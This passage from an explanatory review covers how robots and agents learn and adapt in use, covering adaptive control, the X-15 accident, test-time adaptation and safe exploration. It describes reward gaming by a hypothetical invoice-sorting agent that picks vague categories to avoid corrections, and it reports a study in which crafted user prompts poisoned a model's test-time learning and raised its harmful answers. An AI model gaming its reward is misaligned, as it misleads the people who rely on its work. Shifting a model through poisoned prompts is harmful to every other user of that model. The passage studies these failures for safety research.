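where āₜ is the base policy's action and uₜ is the small network's correction, with each component between −1 and 1. The mask M selects which parts of the movement the network may correct, B sets the largest correction, and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. If B is 5 millimetres, the correction can shift the gripper by at most 5 millimetres along each axis. The network receives a reward for completing its own step, so it learns even when a later step fails.

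The tasks included putting earbuds into their case, inserting a cable and sorting LEGO bricks. After an average of tens of minutes of practice per task, the rate of complete success rose from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from 50% to 95% on a single arm. People chose the weak steps, set the bounds and gave a few demonstrations of each step. Coding agents wrote the programs that turn corrections on, judge success and reset the scene. During practice, people reset the objects when the robot could not, and in the earbud task they checked whether the program had judged success correctly.

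Freezing the base policy also prevents it from forgetting anything, and each correction acts only in the step it was trained for. But a small correction cannot produce behaviour very different from the original, so PARTS might teach the inspection robot to place a foot more precisely, but probably not to walk on three legs.

#### Learning from one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, began without a trained policy. They gave their system, AutoSERL, one recording of a person guiding the robot through the task. They tested it on six tasks, including inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer.

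A program uses the recording to correct the robot in place of a human supervisor. It compares the arm's position with a section of the recorded path that moves forward during the attempt. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from that section, the program steers it back to within 5 millimetres. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point on the path and replays the next part of the recording. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops helping.

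AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts on every task, after 8 minutes of training for the two insertion tasks and 25 to 45 minutes for the others. An earlier method, SERL, started with 20 demonstrations and succeeded in at most 20 of 50 attempts after the same training time. HIL-SERL, in which a person intervenes during practice, took 6 to 70 minutes to match AutoSERL's score and was faster on only one task.

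The help had to both steer the arm back and free it when stuck, and it had to stop eventually. On the insertion tasks, a version that only steered the arm back did worse than SERL, because the steering sometimes led the arm into near-failures. On the drawer task, a version that never stopped helping improved at first and then got worse, as the policy came to depend on the corrections. When the help met both requirements, the robot could improve on the demonstrations, as with the plug, where it turned a clumsy demonstration of 99 steps into a movement of 54.

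People still labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. In the main tests, the objects and the robot also started in the same positions every time. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, and AutoSERL again did better than SERL. But its recovery method depends on a recorded path that worked once, and a damaged robot has no recording of itself walking well with the damage. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot handle tasks that fail in many different ways.

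#### Rewriting the program instead of the weights

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system in which a language model writes the robot's control program. The agent works through the task step by step, then turns what succeeded into code, tests the code on the robot and repairs it after failures. What the agent learns is stored in the program and the agent's notes, and no network's weights change.

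The five tabletop tasks took about two and a half to six hours each. In the air-fryer task, the robot had to open a drawer, put in a banana and close it. The first success took about 75 minutes, including exploration. The agent then wrote a program and ran it nine times, and four of the last five runs succeeded without help. In a peg-insertion task, the robot fitted three pegs into holes with 0.1 millimetres of clearance, but the user supervised throughout and the agent never ran an unattended program.

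In one trial, the learning loop followed a safer order, with the robot stopping until its new code had been tested. The robot had learned to watch an operator hide a cube under one of several cups and shuffle them, and then to find the cube. When the operator hid the cube in a new way, the program did not recognise what had happened and stopped before moving the arm. The agent wrote a detector for the new case, tested it on the new recording and on all seven recordings so far, and resumed a minute later. The robot then found the cube. Domberg and Schildbach's car, by contrast, kept driving while it learned. Testing on old recordings also guards against forgetting, because it shows whether the repair has broken anything that used to work. Recordings could test this repair because the fault was in perception, but a recording of a stumble cannot show whether a new gait would have prevented it.

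Practice still caused damage. A robot arm hit a camera with its elbow, and a mobile robot swung its base into a cabinet, although an operator had to enable all movement and the software refused commands that broke its safety limits. After each collision the agent added a rule to prevent another, so it had to make a mistake once before it learned to avoid it, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs several mistakes. Across all of Huang and colleagues' simulated and real experiments, the agents' model calls cost more than $100,000.

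| System | Practice on the robot | Before | After | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS, two-armed robot | tens of minutes per task on average | 32% | 61% | choosing weak steps, demonstrations, some resets and checks |
| PARTS, single arm | tens of minutes | 50% | 95% | choosing weak steps, demonstrations, some resets |
| AutoSERL | 8 to 45 minutes per task | no trained policy | 50 of 50 on each task | one demonstration, labels for success |
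| RAX, air fryer | just under 3 hours | no program | 4 of the last 5 runs without help | resets, moving objects |

These experiments took place in supervised practice areas, with the task and the robot's body largely fixed. They are good evidence that robots can now learn precise movements in less than an hour of practice, but much weaker evidence about how a robot would adapt after breaking down at work, where nobody resets the scene, labels its attempts or stands ready to stop it.

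#### Learning from failures in use

Some developers use failures from deployment to retrain a robot's policy in simulation, so that the robot doesn't experiment while in use. In *F4R* (2026), an agent diagnoses a failed attempt and reconstructs its conditions in a simulator, where the policy trains before it is put back on the robot. Later failures guide the next round. On physical robots, this worked better than training on additional demonstrations with a matched budget. Training in simulation keeps the experiments away from people and equipment, but the first failure still happens in use, and the simulator has to reproduce what caused it.

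Robots can also learn from the experience of a whole fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) presents a method that takes a robot's failed attempt, such as missing the corner of a T-shirt it was folding, and looks for similar moments in which robots in the fleet succeeded. Its training run with 96 robots included pauses for resets, robot errors and operators' breaks, so it too relied on people nearby. Training may be moving closer to ordinary service. *FailPatch* (2026) cites two projects, SOP and Learning while Deploying, that continue to train policies online across fleets of physical robots. A fleet can gather rare experience faster than one robot, but when robots share a policy, a bad update also reaches those whose own conditions never changed.

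## How adaptation itself can cause failures

Updating an agent can cause harm separate from any caused by the change that prompted the update. Control engineers met this problem long before anyone trained a robot with reinforcement learning, because they began building autopilots that adjusted themselves in flight in the 1950s. These controllers had only a few adjustable numbers, so their failures are easier to trace than those of a neural network.

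### Adaptive control and instability

A conventional autopilot compares the aircraft's motion with the pilot's command and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the difference, by a factor called the gain. A gain that works at low altitude may be much too weak in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, so engineers wanted controllers that could change their own gains.

In model-reference adaptive control, the engineer specifies a reference model, which calculates how an ideal machine would respond to each command. The tracking error e is the machine's actual output y minus the model's output yₘ. An adaptation law then changes the gains in proportion to this error. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early version from 1958, the MIT rule:

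dθ/dt = −k e ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a gain and k sets the speed of adaptation. The rule reduces the squared error, much as gradient descent does when it trains a neural network.

Suppose that the inspection robot's controller multiplies each commanded speed r by a gain θ, and that the knee then turns at speed y = bθr, where b is the strength of the motor. In a healthy knee, b = 1 and θ = 1. If b falls to 1/3 and the reference model is simply yₘ = r, the error is e = (bθ − 1)r and the rule becomes

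dθ/dt = −k b r² (bθ − 1)

The gain rises from 1 and settles at 3, where the knee again moves at the commanded speed. This works only if the motor has power to spare. If the motor is already turning as fast as it can, the error never disappears and the gain keeps growing.

The rule can also overshoot. If a computer applies it in steps of one time unit, each update multiplies the error in θ by 1 − kb²r². At a walking speed for which kb²r² = 0.5, the error halves each time. If the robot walks three times as fast with its knee in the same condition, kb²r² rises to 4.5. Each update then moves θ to the opposite side of its correct value and 3.5 times as far away, so the adaptation is unstable.

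Delay has a similar effect, because the gain keeps rising after it has already risen enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule can become unstable when the adjustment lags far enough behind the measurement. From the 1960s, engineers therefore developed laws of the form

dθ/dt = −k(t) e φ

The signal φ and the scaling k(t) were chosen so that the whole system could be proved stable. The proofs use a Lyapunov function, a measure of the system's total error that never increases, like the energy in a system with friction.

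### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. The third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which used a reference model. The controller raised its gains until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a preset size, rather than adjusting the gains in proportion to the tracking error. The high gains made the aircraft follow the model closely at almost any speed and altitude.

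NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and concludes that the system was better than the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. At high altitude, however, its gains rose to their maximum because the control surfaces had almost no effect. The gains should have fallen quickly as the aircraft came down into thicker air, but slack in the mechanical controls delayed the drop. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, partly because the pitch gain was far too high.

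On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to 266,000 feet (about 81 kilometres). One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. During the climb, the aircraft began to drift off its heading, but ground control could not monitor heading. A controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later Adams reported a spin.

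Adams recovered from the spin at about 36 kilometres and entered an upside-down dive. According to NASA's biography of him, *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But seven seconds after he left the spin, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. Because the surfaces were already moving at their limit, they could no longer damp the aircraft's motion. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

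Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, separate causes from contributing factors. The arcing set off the accident. They find that the latent cause behind it was that managers had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment. The immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data. They list the MH-96 as a contributing factor because engineers already knew it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Another factor was that Adams apparently forgot to disengage it when he switched to manual control.

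The original accident board put more of the blame on Adams, citing distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, but both accounts conclude that the oscillation broke up the aircraft. The adaptive controller probably made the accident fatal, though it did not cause the initial problem. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to then that killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident is not enough to estimate an accident rate, and few crewed vehicles have had such controllers.

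*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reports simulations of the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and with a modern adaptive controller. The simulations represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft lost control with the MH-96 but completed the manoeuvre with the modern controller. When a control surface reached the limit of its travel, the modern controller calculated how much of the tracking error this caused and did not adapt to that part. This kept the gain from rising without limit, as it can when a motor is already at full speed.

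Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. Their simulation is too limited to support this claim, because it did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin and crudely represented the fault as a loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The real fault also gave the pilot false information.

### Unmodelled dynamics

By the end of the 1970s, engineers had adaptive controllers with proofs of stability. But the proofs assumed that the engineer knew the general form of the machine's equations and was uncertain only about the numbers in them. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no physical machine satisfies this assumption. Legs flex and motors respond late, and a simple model leaves out these effects,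 called unmodelled dynamics, which matter most at high frequencies.

The simplest law that Rohrs and colleagues analysed changes each gain in proportion to the product of a measured signal w and the error e. Suppose that a small regular disturbance, such as hum from the mains electricity, gets into a sensor reading. The controller uses that reading to calculate both w and e, so both contain a wave of the same frequency:

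w = b + c sin ωt

e = a sin(ωt + ϕ)

Adding up their product over time gives

∫ w e dt = ½ a c cos ϕ · t + terms that stay bounded

The first term grows for as long as the disturbance lasts, unless cos ϕ is zero. Even a disturbance that averages zero therefore pushes the gain steadily in one direction. As the gain grows, the controller reacts more strongly at frequencies where its model is wrong, until the machine becomes unstable. In some of the simulations, the output appeared to settle while a gain kept drifting, so a person watching only the output would have had little warning.

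Rohrs and colleagues found a second cause of instability. If the command oscillates at a frequency where the machine's response lags half a cycle behind, the correction reinforces the error. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms "with confidence" in practical designs. They analyzed particular controllers with simple equations, so their work does not prove that a neural network will drift in the same way.

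### Persistent excitation

The gain can drift unnoticed because ordinary operation often does not reveal its correct value. Suppose that a controller calculates its output as

u = k₁r + k₂y

and that the command r and the measured output y both stay at 1. Then only the sum k₁ + k₂ affects u. The gains 3 and −2 give the same result as 30 and −29, and no amount of data from this steady state can distinguish between them. But with the second pair, the controller reacts to a small change in y more than 14 times as strongly, which could shake the machine apart.

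To learn both gains, the controller needs signals that vary in enough different ways, a condition called persistent excitation. If φ is the list of signals that the gains multiply, it requires a length of time T and a positive number α such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI over every interval of length T

where I is the identity matrix. In words, every possible combination of the signals must have a minimum amount of activity in every interval. In the example, the combination r − y is always zero, so the condition fails.

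Accurate learning thus conflicts with smooth operation. A robot that walks down a corridor at constant speed learns little about its knee. It has to change speed or put different loads on the joint to learn more. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a good controller needs both probing, to learn about the machine, and caution, to keep it stable. They equate probing with exploration in machine learning, and caution with exploitation. Smooth routine work also makes catastrophic forgetting more likely in a neural network.

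### Engineering remedies

One remedy is to add small probing movements to the command, so that the data can determine the gains. On an aircraft, these movements would shake the crew and wear out the actuators. They can also make the problem worse if they contain the high frequencies at which the model is wrong. Another remedy is to stop adapting when the signals carry too little information.

Engineers also modify the adaptation law itself to limit drift. With a dead zone, the controller ignores errors small enough to be noise. With leakage, an added term pulls each gain back towards a default value. With projection, the gain cannot leave a range set in advance. However, a dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected, leakage pulls even a correct gain towards the default, and projection works only if the right gain lies within the range. If engineers had set that range for a healthy knee, it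 might not include the gain of 3 that the damaged one needs.

Projection has solved the problem that Rohrs and colleagues posed, at least in a simple case. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that projection keeps the adaptive system within bounds for any command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Their proof covers machines whose modelled state is a single number. A system can also run badly while staying within finite bounds; a leg, for example, can still shake violently. A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes practically meaningful stability margins as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

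Designers can also limit the role of adaptation. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive component. This component makes the controller respond more strongly when the tracking error is excessive and less strongly when undesirable frequencies appear (NASA, 2015). In 2013, an F/A-18 jet running the adaptive software flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's behaviour. VanZwieten (2017) reports that the component made the system considerably more robust in test cases without reducing performance in the conditions for which engineers had designed the rocket. This is a convincing way to use adaptation when a good fixed controller already exists, but the inspection robot's old gait may no longer be good enough to serve as one. Engineers can also have a trusted backup controller take over when adaptation goes wrong.

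### Learning from the agent's own guesses

An adaptive autopilot can at least measure its error, because the reference model supplies a target. An image classifier in use has no labels to compare its answers with. TENT, the method from 2020 that raised accuracy in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, uses the network's own uncertainty instead. If the network assigns probability p_c to class c, the entropy of its prediction is

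H = −Σ p_c log p_c

With two classes, a prediction of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. TENT adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions.

The effect is easiest to see with two classes and a single score z, where the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy makes a positive z more positive and a negative z more negative, so each update strengthens whichever answer is already ahead, whether or not it is right. This can still improve accuracy, because the model uses the same parameters for every picture. If most of the answers are right, updates that strengthen the right answers may also correct some of the wrong ones.

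The same sharing can spread mistakes. Suppose the inspection robot's network uses camera images to classify floor as wet or dry, and steam makes many wet patches look dry. The updates increase the network's confidence in "dry", so it starts to classify some borderline wet patches as dry, and these then contribute to the next update. Eventually the network may classify every floor as dry with near certainty. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains that such a collapse satisfies the training objective, because always predicting the same class with complete confidence gives the lowest possible entropy.

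*RDumb++* (2026) describes TENT as highly effective when changes are mild or short but prone to collapse over long streams of changing images. Guha Majumdar and Saha used a fresh copy of the network for each condition, which kept errors from building up over such a stream. A deployed agent would need someone to set up similar resets.

Some later methods adapt only to pictures on which the network is confident and skip those that resemble earlier ones. *RDumb++* reports that this slows the collapse but does not prevent it when conditions change rapidly. RDumb, a method from 2023, adds a cruder safeguard by restoring a stored copy of the network at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. This helps because errors compound over many updates, and a reset interrupts that process.

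The interval between resets is hard to choose, because resetting too early discards useful adaptation and resetting too late leaves the agent running a collapsed network. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that periodic resets suit only the standard benchmarks, where conditions change at regular intervals. Its method measures how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes and resets when this departs from its long-term average. It also resets selectively, to keep more of what the network has learned.

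Repeatedly predicting the same class is a sensible warning sign but not proof of an error. If the robot spends an hour in a dry corridor, a correct network will also predict "dry" every time. Resetting a network to earlier weights is riskier when it controls the robot's gait than when it interprets camera images, because restoring the weights from before the knee failed would bring back the gait that made the robot fall.

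### Corrupted and gamed feedback

An agent can also receive incorrect feedback from outside. The MH-96 used the oscillation of the control surfaces to detect when its gain was too high. On one flight, electrical noise produced a similar signal, and the controller cut its gains. NASA reports that performance became so poor that the pilot switched to the manual system. A novelty can corrupt a robot's feedback directly. If the inspection robot estimates its progress from the movement of its legs, it will overestimate its speed when its feet slip on a wet floor, and an update could teach it to slip more.

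Users can deliberately feed bad data to a language model that learns from their prompts. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied one such learning method in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper published by Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. The model answers each prompt several times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that match it receive a reward of 1, all others receive 0, and reinforcement learning then updates the weights. Like TENT, the method strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

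They tested two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over 250 updates. The models adapted to competition mathematics problems, either alone or mixed with prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. They then used another model to measure the share of harmful responses to such prompts. The table gives results for one standard set of harmful prompts, on which about 22% of Qwen's answers and 1% of Llama's were harmful before the updates.

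| Data for the updates | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: maths accuracy | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | little change | 37.7% | little change | 10.8% |
| Maths and the standard harmful prompts | fell | 29.6% | stayed near 1% | 2.1% |
| Prompts designed to exploit the reward | rose to nearly 35% | 19.1% | rose to 45% | 3.3% |

With the standard harmful prompts, Qwen became safer because it already refused most of them, and the updates reinforced refusal. Another set of prompts already drew harmful answers from both models more than 80% of the time, and that rate stayed high or rose slightly. Khattar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the method compares answers, which is by their last words. Refusals tend to end more alike than harmful answers do, so they win the vote more clearly. The gain in safety could therefore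 disappear if the developers changed how the method compares answers.

The specially designed prompts overcame this by making harmful compliance part of what earned the reward. Llama's result is more worrying because the model had resisted nearly all of the test prompts before it adapted. The models got worse at mathematics even when they became no less safe. Khattar and colleagues report no run with harmless prompts on other subjects, so this loss might come partly from training on less relevant data. The experiment also tested only two small models and one learning method, which is a narrow basis for predicting how current systems would behave. But it clearly shows that one person's prompts can change how a model answers everyone else, which cannot happen through the weights of a frozen model.

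Feedback can mislead even when nobody tampers with it. An agent games its feedback when it finds behaviour that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, suppose a software agent sorts invoices and receives a reward whenever its user makes no correction. It could get more reward by sorting accurately or by choosing vague categories in which mistakes are hard to spot. Restoring an earlier version would remove the bad habit, but the agent would probably learn it again if the reward stayed the same.

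## Exploring within safety limits

Counting harm as a separate cost, and not just as lost reward, lets designers limit it directly. The task then becomes a constrained Markov decision process. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the aim is to

maximise J_r(π)  subject to  J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is a budget that the designer chooses. SCARED used a limit of this kind for each episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that this separation stops an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. That is true only of harm that the cost covers. If the inspection robot incurs a cost for falling but none for blocking a fire exit, it can still block the exit without penalty.

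### What a limit on average cost allows

A limit on expected cost allows occasional bad episodes, as with SCARED. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per round of the plant, the limit allows the robot to fall in one round out of 100 on average, whether it lands on an empty floor or on a person.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. Wendl and colleagues' theory, like much of the field, gives later costs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts as only 0.007, so a policy that fell at step 500 of every round would stay within the budget of 0.01. In their experiments, though, they added up the costs without discounting.

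A hard constraint forbids unsafe states at every step. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) argues that limits on total cost or the probability of harm may not be enough where safety is critical, and adds a limit on individual states. A hard constraint is more difficult to guarantee because one unlucky step violates it.

The timing of the guarantee matters too. According to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only once they have converged. With SCARED, for example, the agent has to exceed its budget before the penalty on costs grows. Safe exploration requires instead that

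J_c(πₙ) ≤ d  for every n = 1, 2, 3, …

where πₙ is the policy that the agent uses in episode n. Vignola and colleagues point out that this is generally impossible without prior knowledge, since nobody could certify even the first policy. All the methods below therefore start with something that engineers believe to be safe.

### Expanding a safe set

The best-known way to build on such a start is SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues published in 2015. It works as follows:

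1. Engineers supply at least one setting that they know to be safe.
2. The robot tries a safe setting and measures how well it performs and how safe it is.
3. A Gaussian process uses the measurements to predict the safety of untried settings. For each setting x, it gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is larger for settings unlike any the robot has tried.
4. The program adds x to the safe set if the pessimistic estimate μ(x) − βσ(x) is above the safety threshold. The number β sets the margin of caution.
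5. The robot picks its next trial from the enlarged safe set. It favours settings that might perform well or might show whether others just outside the set are safe. It then goes back to step 2.

Suppose that the inspection robot is looking for a safe walking speed with its bad knee. Its safety score is positive as long as it keeps its balance, so the threshold is 0, and β is 2. For a slow walk, the model predicts a mean of 1.0 with a deviation of 0.3:

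1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4

The robot may try this speed. For a brisker walk, the mean is 0.9 and the deviation 0.6:

0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.3

The robot must not try the brisker walk yet, although its expected score is nearly as good, because the prediction is too uncertain. It tries a similar speed that is already in the safe set. If this leaves the mean at 0.9 but cuts the deviation to 0.4, the estimate becomes

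0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1

and the brisker walk joins the safe set.

How much the robot learns from a similar speed depends on how smoothly the engineers assume safety to vary. A common choice is that the scores at settings x and z have the correlation

ρ = exp(−(x − z)² / 2l²)

where the lengthscale l is roughly the distance over which settings behave alike. In the simplest case, one trial without measurement noise multiplies the deviation at the other setting by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of about 0.75 is enough to cut 0.6 to 0.4. If the engineers had assumed a lengthscale twice as long, the same trial would have cut the deviation to 0.22 and raised the pessimistic estimate to 0.46. The robot would then move on to faster speeds with too little evidence.

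Even with the right lengthscale, a setting whose pessimistic estimate is exactly 0 has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If the robot tried 30 such settings and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be about 50%. Proofs of safety therefore use a larger β that grows as the robot collects data, though researchers often keep β fixed in practice.

In 2016 Berkenkamp and colleagues used the approach to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Wendl and colleagues count this work among the approach's real-world successes, but say such methods handle only a few parameters and usually ignore how one action changes the situation for the next. SafeOpt could therefore choose a walking speed but not train a neural network to walk.

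### Exploring unfamiliar ground

A rover must drive to a spot five metres away before it can measure the ground there, and it may slide on the way. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends safe-set expansion to this case. Its method, S.S. Explorer, learns a function q(x) that gives the danger at each place x, such as the steepness of a slope. High values are bad here, so the robot compares the upper end of its estimate with the threshold. The method also assumes a limit on how fast danger changes with distance. If the upper estimate at one point is 3, the threshold is 4, and danger rises by at most 2 per metre, everything within half a metre of that point is safe.

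To join the safe set, a place must also have a way back to ground the robot already knows, and the robot must be safe wherever it might slide on its way there. The program keeps a second, optimistic set of places that might prove safe after more measurements. To learn about a promising place in this set, the robot measures nearby points that are in the safe set but still uncertain.

Shinde and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground robot that moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. In 80 runs it always reached its goal and never entered an unsafe area. With an earlier method that ignores sliding, the robot entered an unsafe area in 65% of runs.

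In another experiment with S.S. Explorer, objects on a table served as a kind of terrain. A robot arm had to push its way between containers that looked alike but differed in weight and balance, without tipping any of them too far. In a physical demonstration, the arm crossed a table of Pringles cans in both an easy and a hard arrangement and kept every can within the limit. A controller that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over, but it ignored safety, so the comparison shows little about how S.S. Explorer would perform against another method that accounts for safety.

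### Limits on whole policies

An agent that retrains its network needs a limit that applies to policies. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, relies on an older policy from a simulator or from recordings. This policy must stay within the budget under every model of the robot that is plausible at the start. Before each action, SOOPER calculates

Φ = C + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ)

where C is the discounted cost of the episode so far and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action aₜ and then following the older policy. The learner acts if Φ is below the budget d, and otherwise the older policy takes over.

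Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. If the robot has used 3 of it so far and Q is 5, the total is 8 and the learner may act. If the robot has used 6 and Q is still 5, the total is 11 and the older policy takes over. Each action the learner takes therefore leaves enough of the budget for the older policy to finish the episode.

The learner trains inside a learned model, where a simulated attempt ends as soon as the older policy would take over. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the older policy would have earned from that point, so it gains by avoiding takeovers whenever it can do better itself.

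Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, draws M sample models of the robot that fit the initial knowledge, and narrows them as data arrive. A policy must stay within a slightly reduced budget in every sample:

J_c(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ  for m = 1, …, M

For example, suppose d is 10, Δ is 1, and a policy has predicted costs of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9.5 in five samples. The average is 6.9, but the algorithm rejects the policy because 9.5 exceeds 9.

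The reduction Δ covers the difference between the real robot and the sample closest to it. The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close. If each sample had a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one was. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can require many samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice.

A pessimistic agent may at first reject the best policy because that policy looks unsafe under some plausible model. If the agent only pursued reward, it might never collect the data needed to show that the policy is safe. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting uncertain conditions. SBSRL requires each policy to collect a minimum amount of information and otherwise lets it pursue reward.

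Both groups tested their algorithms on a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind some tyres. SOOPER's older policy came from a simulator, and SBSRL started from recordings of the real car. In both experiments, the safety penalties stayed within the limit throughout learning. In SBSRL's experiment, a version that enforced the limit only on the average prediction had higher penalties.

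These results on fast physical machines are encouraging, but the limit still applied to expected cost. SBSRL's cost measured the energy the car lost in collisions, so a light bump could fall within the budget. The budget cannot be zero, because the proof requires a starting policy whose expected cost is below it by some margin. The proofs also rest on mathematical conditions that nobody checked for the neural networks in the cars. Each attempt began with the car back at its starting position, which a robot working alone cannot arrange. Both groups name learning without resets as an open problem.

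### Learning beforehand how to explore

In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy in a simulator to explore near the edge of familiar conditions while doing its job, then keep it fixed during deployment. Engineers can test how it explores beforehand and use the data it collects for the next round of offline retraining. This partly answers Hamadanian and colleagues' objection that recordings of an old policy often don't show better behaviour.

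The method needs a function U(s) that gives an upper limit on the simulator's error in each state s. The designer picks a level U_mid at which conditions are unfamiliar enough to be informative but familiar enough for the robot to recover. Simply rewarding the robot for being at this level does not work well, because it goes to one point on the edge and stays there. The reward therefore depends on how the robot moves. For a step Δ from state s, the added reward is

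r′ = α(s) ∇U(s) · Δ + β(s) W∇U(s) · Δ

The gradient ∇U(s) points in the direction where uncertainty grows fastest. The weight α(s) is positive below U_mid and negative above it, so the first term draws the robot to the edge from either side. The matrix W rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the edge. The weight β(s), unrelated to SafeOpt's β, is largest at the edge.

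Roknilamouki and colleagues tested this only on a simulated point moving around a square, and wrote the function U by hand. By the end of training, the point spent more than 75% of its time near the edge, up from about 10% early on, and its unsafe moves had fallen to zero in all five training runs. It explored for much of each 60-step episode and then went to its goal.

Walking would be a much harder test. The edge of a flat square is a line, which the robot can follow in only two directions. A walking robot with 12 joints has at least 24 joint angles and speeds, so it could move along the edge of the safe region in many ways, and the policy might keep circling through one small part of it.

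The table compares the four methods. The "earlier method" is the one that ignores sliding, adapted for the container test.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Test | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | a policy that is safe under every plausible model | physical race car, five repetitions | average cost within the limit throughout | about twice the older policy's reward |
| SBSRL | a limit on the model's error and at least one safe policy | physical race car, three repetitions | average cost within the limit throughout | more reward than the starting policy |
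| S.S. Explorer, ground | a safe starting area, the odds of sliding, how fast danger can change | simulated robot, 80 runs | no violations; 65% of runs with the earlier method | reached the goal in every run; 35% with the earlier method |
| S.S. Explorer, containers | a safe starting area and an estimate of how unpredictable contact is | simulated arm, 55 runs per setting | violations in 0 or 2 runs, depending on the setting; 28 with the earlier method | reached the goal in 42 or 45 runs; 20 with the earlier method |
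| Vector-field reward | a map of how wrong the simulator may be | simulated point, five training runs | unsafe moves fell to zero | reached the goal in nearly every episode |

### When a novelty invalidates the safe set

All these methods can fail if the world changes after the robot has learned what is safe. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a key limitation of both safe sets and cost limits, which assume that the safety constraints stay valid after deployment.

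Suppose the inspection robot has measured its safety score 25 times at its usual walking speed with a healthy knee. The average is 1.2, and single measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the average is therefore 0.1, and the pessimistic estimate is 1.0, well above the limit of 0. Now the knee fails, the true score at that speed drops to −0.5, and the robot falls. If the program adds this result to the other 25, the average becomes 1.13 and the pessimistic estimate 0.94, so the speed stays in the safe set. If every later trial also scores −0.5, the robot will fall 44 times before the estimate drops below 0. With a longer record of safe walking, it would fall more times.

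A Gaussian process has the same weakness. The variance of its prediction at x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(x)

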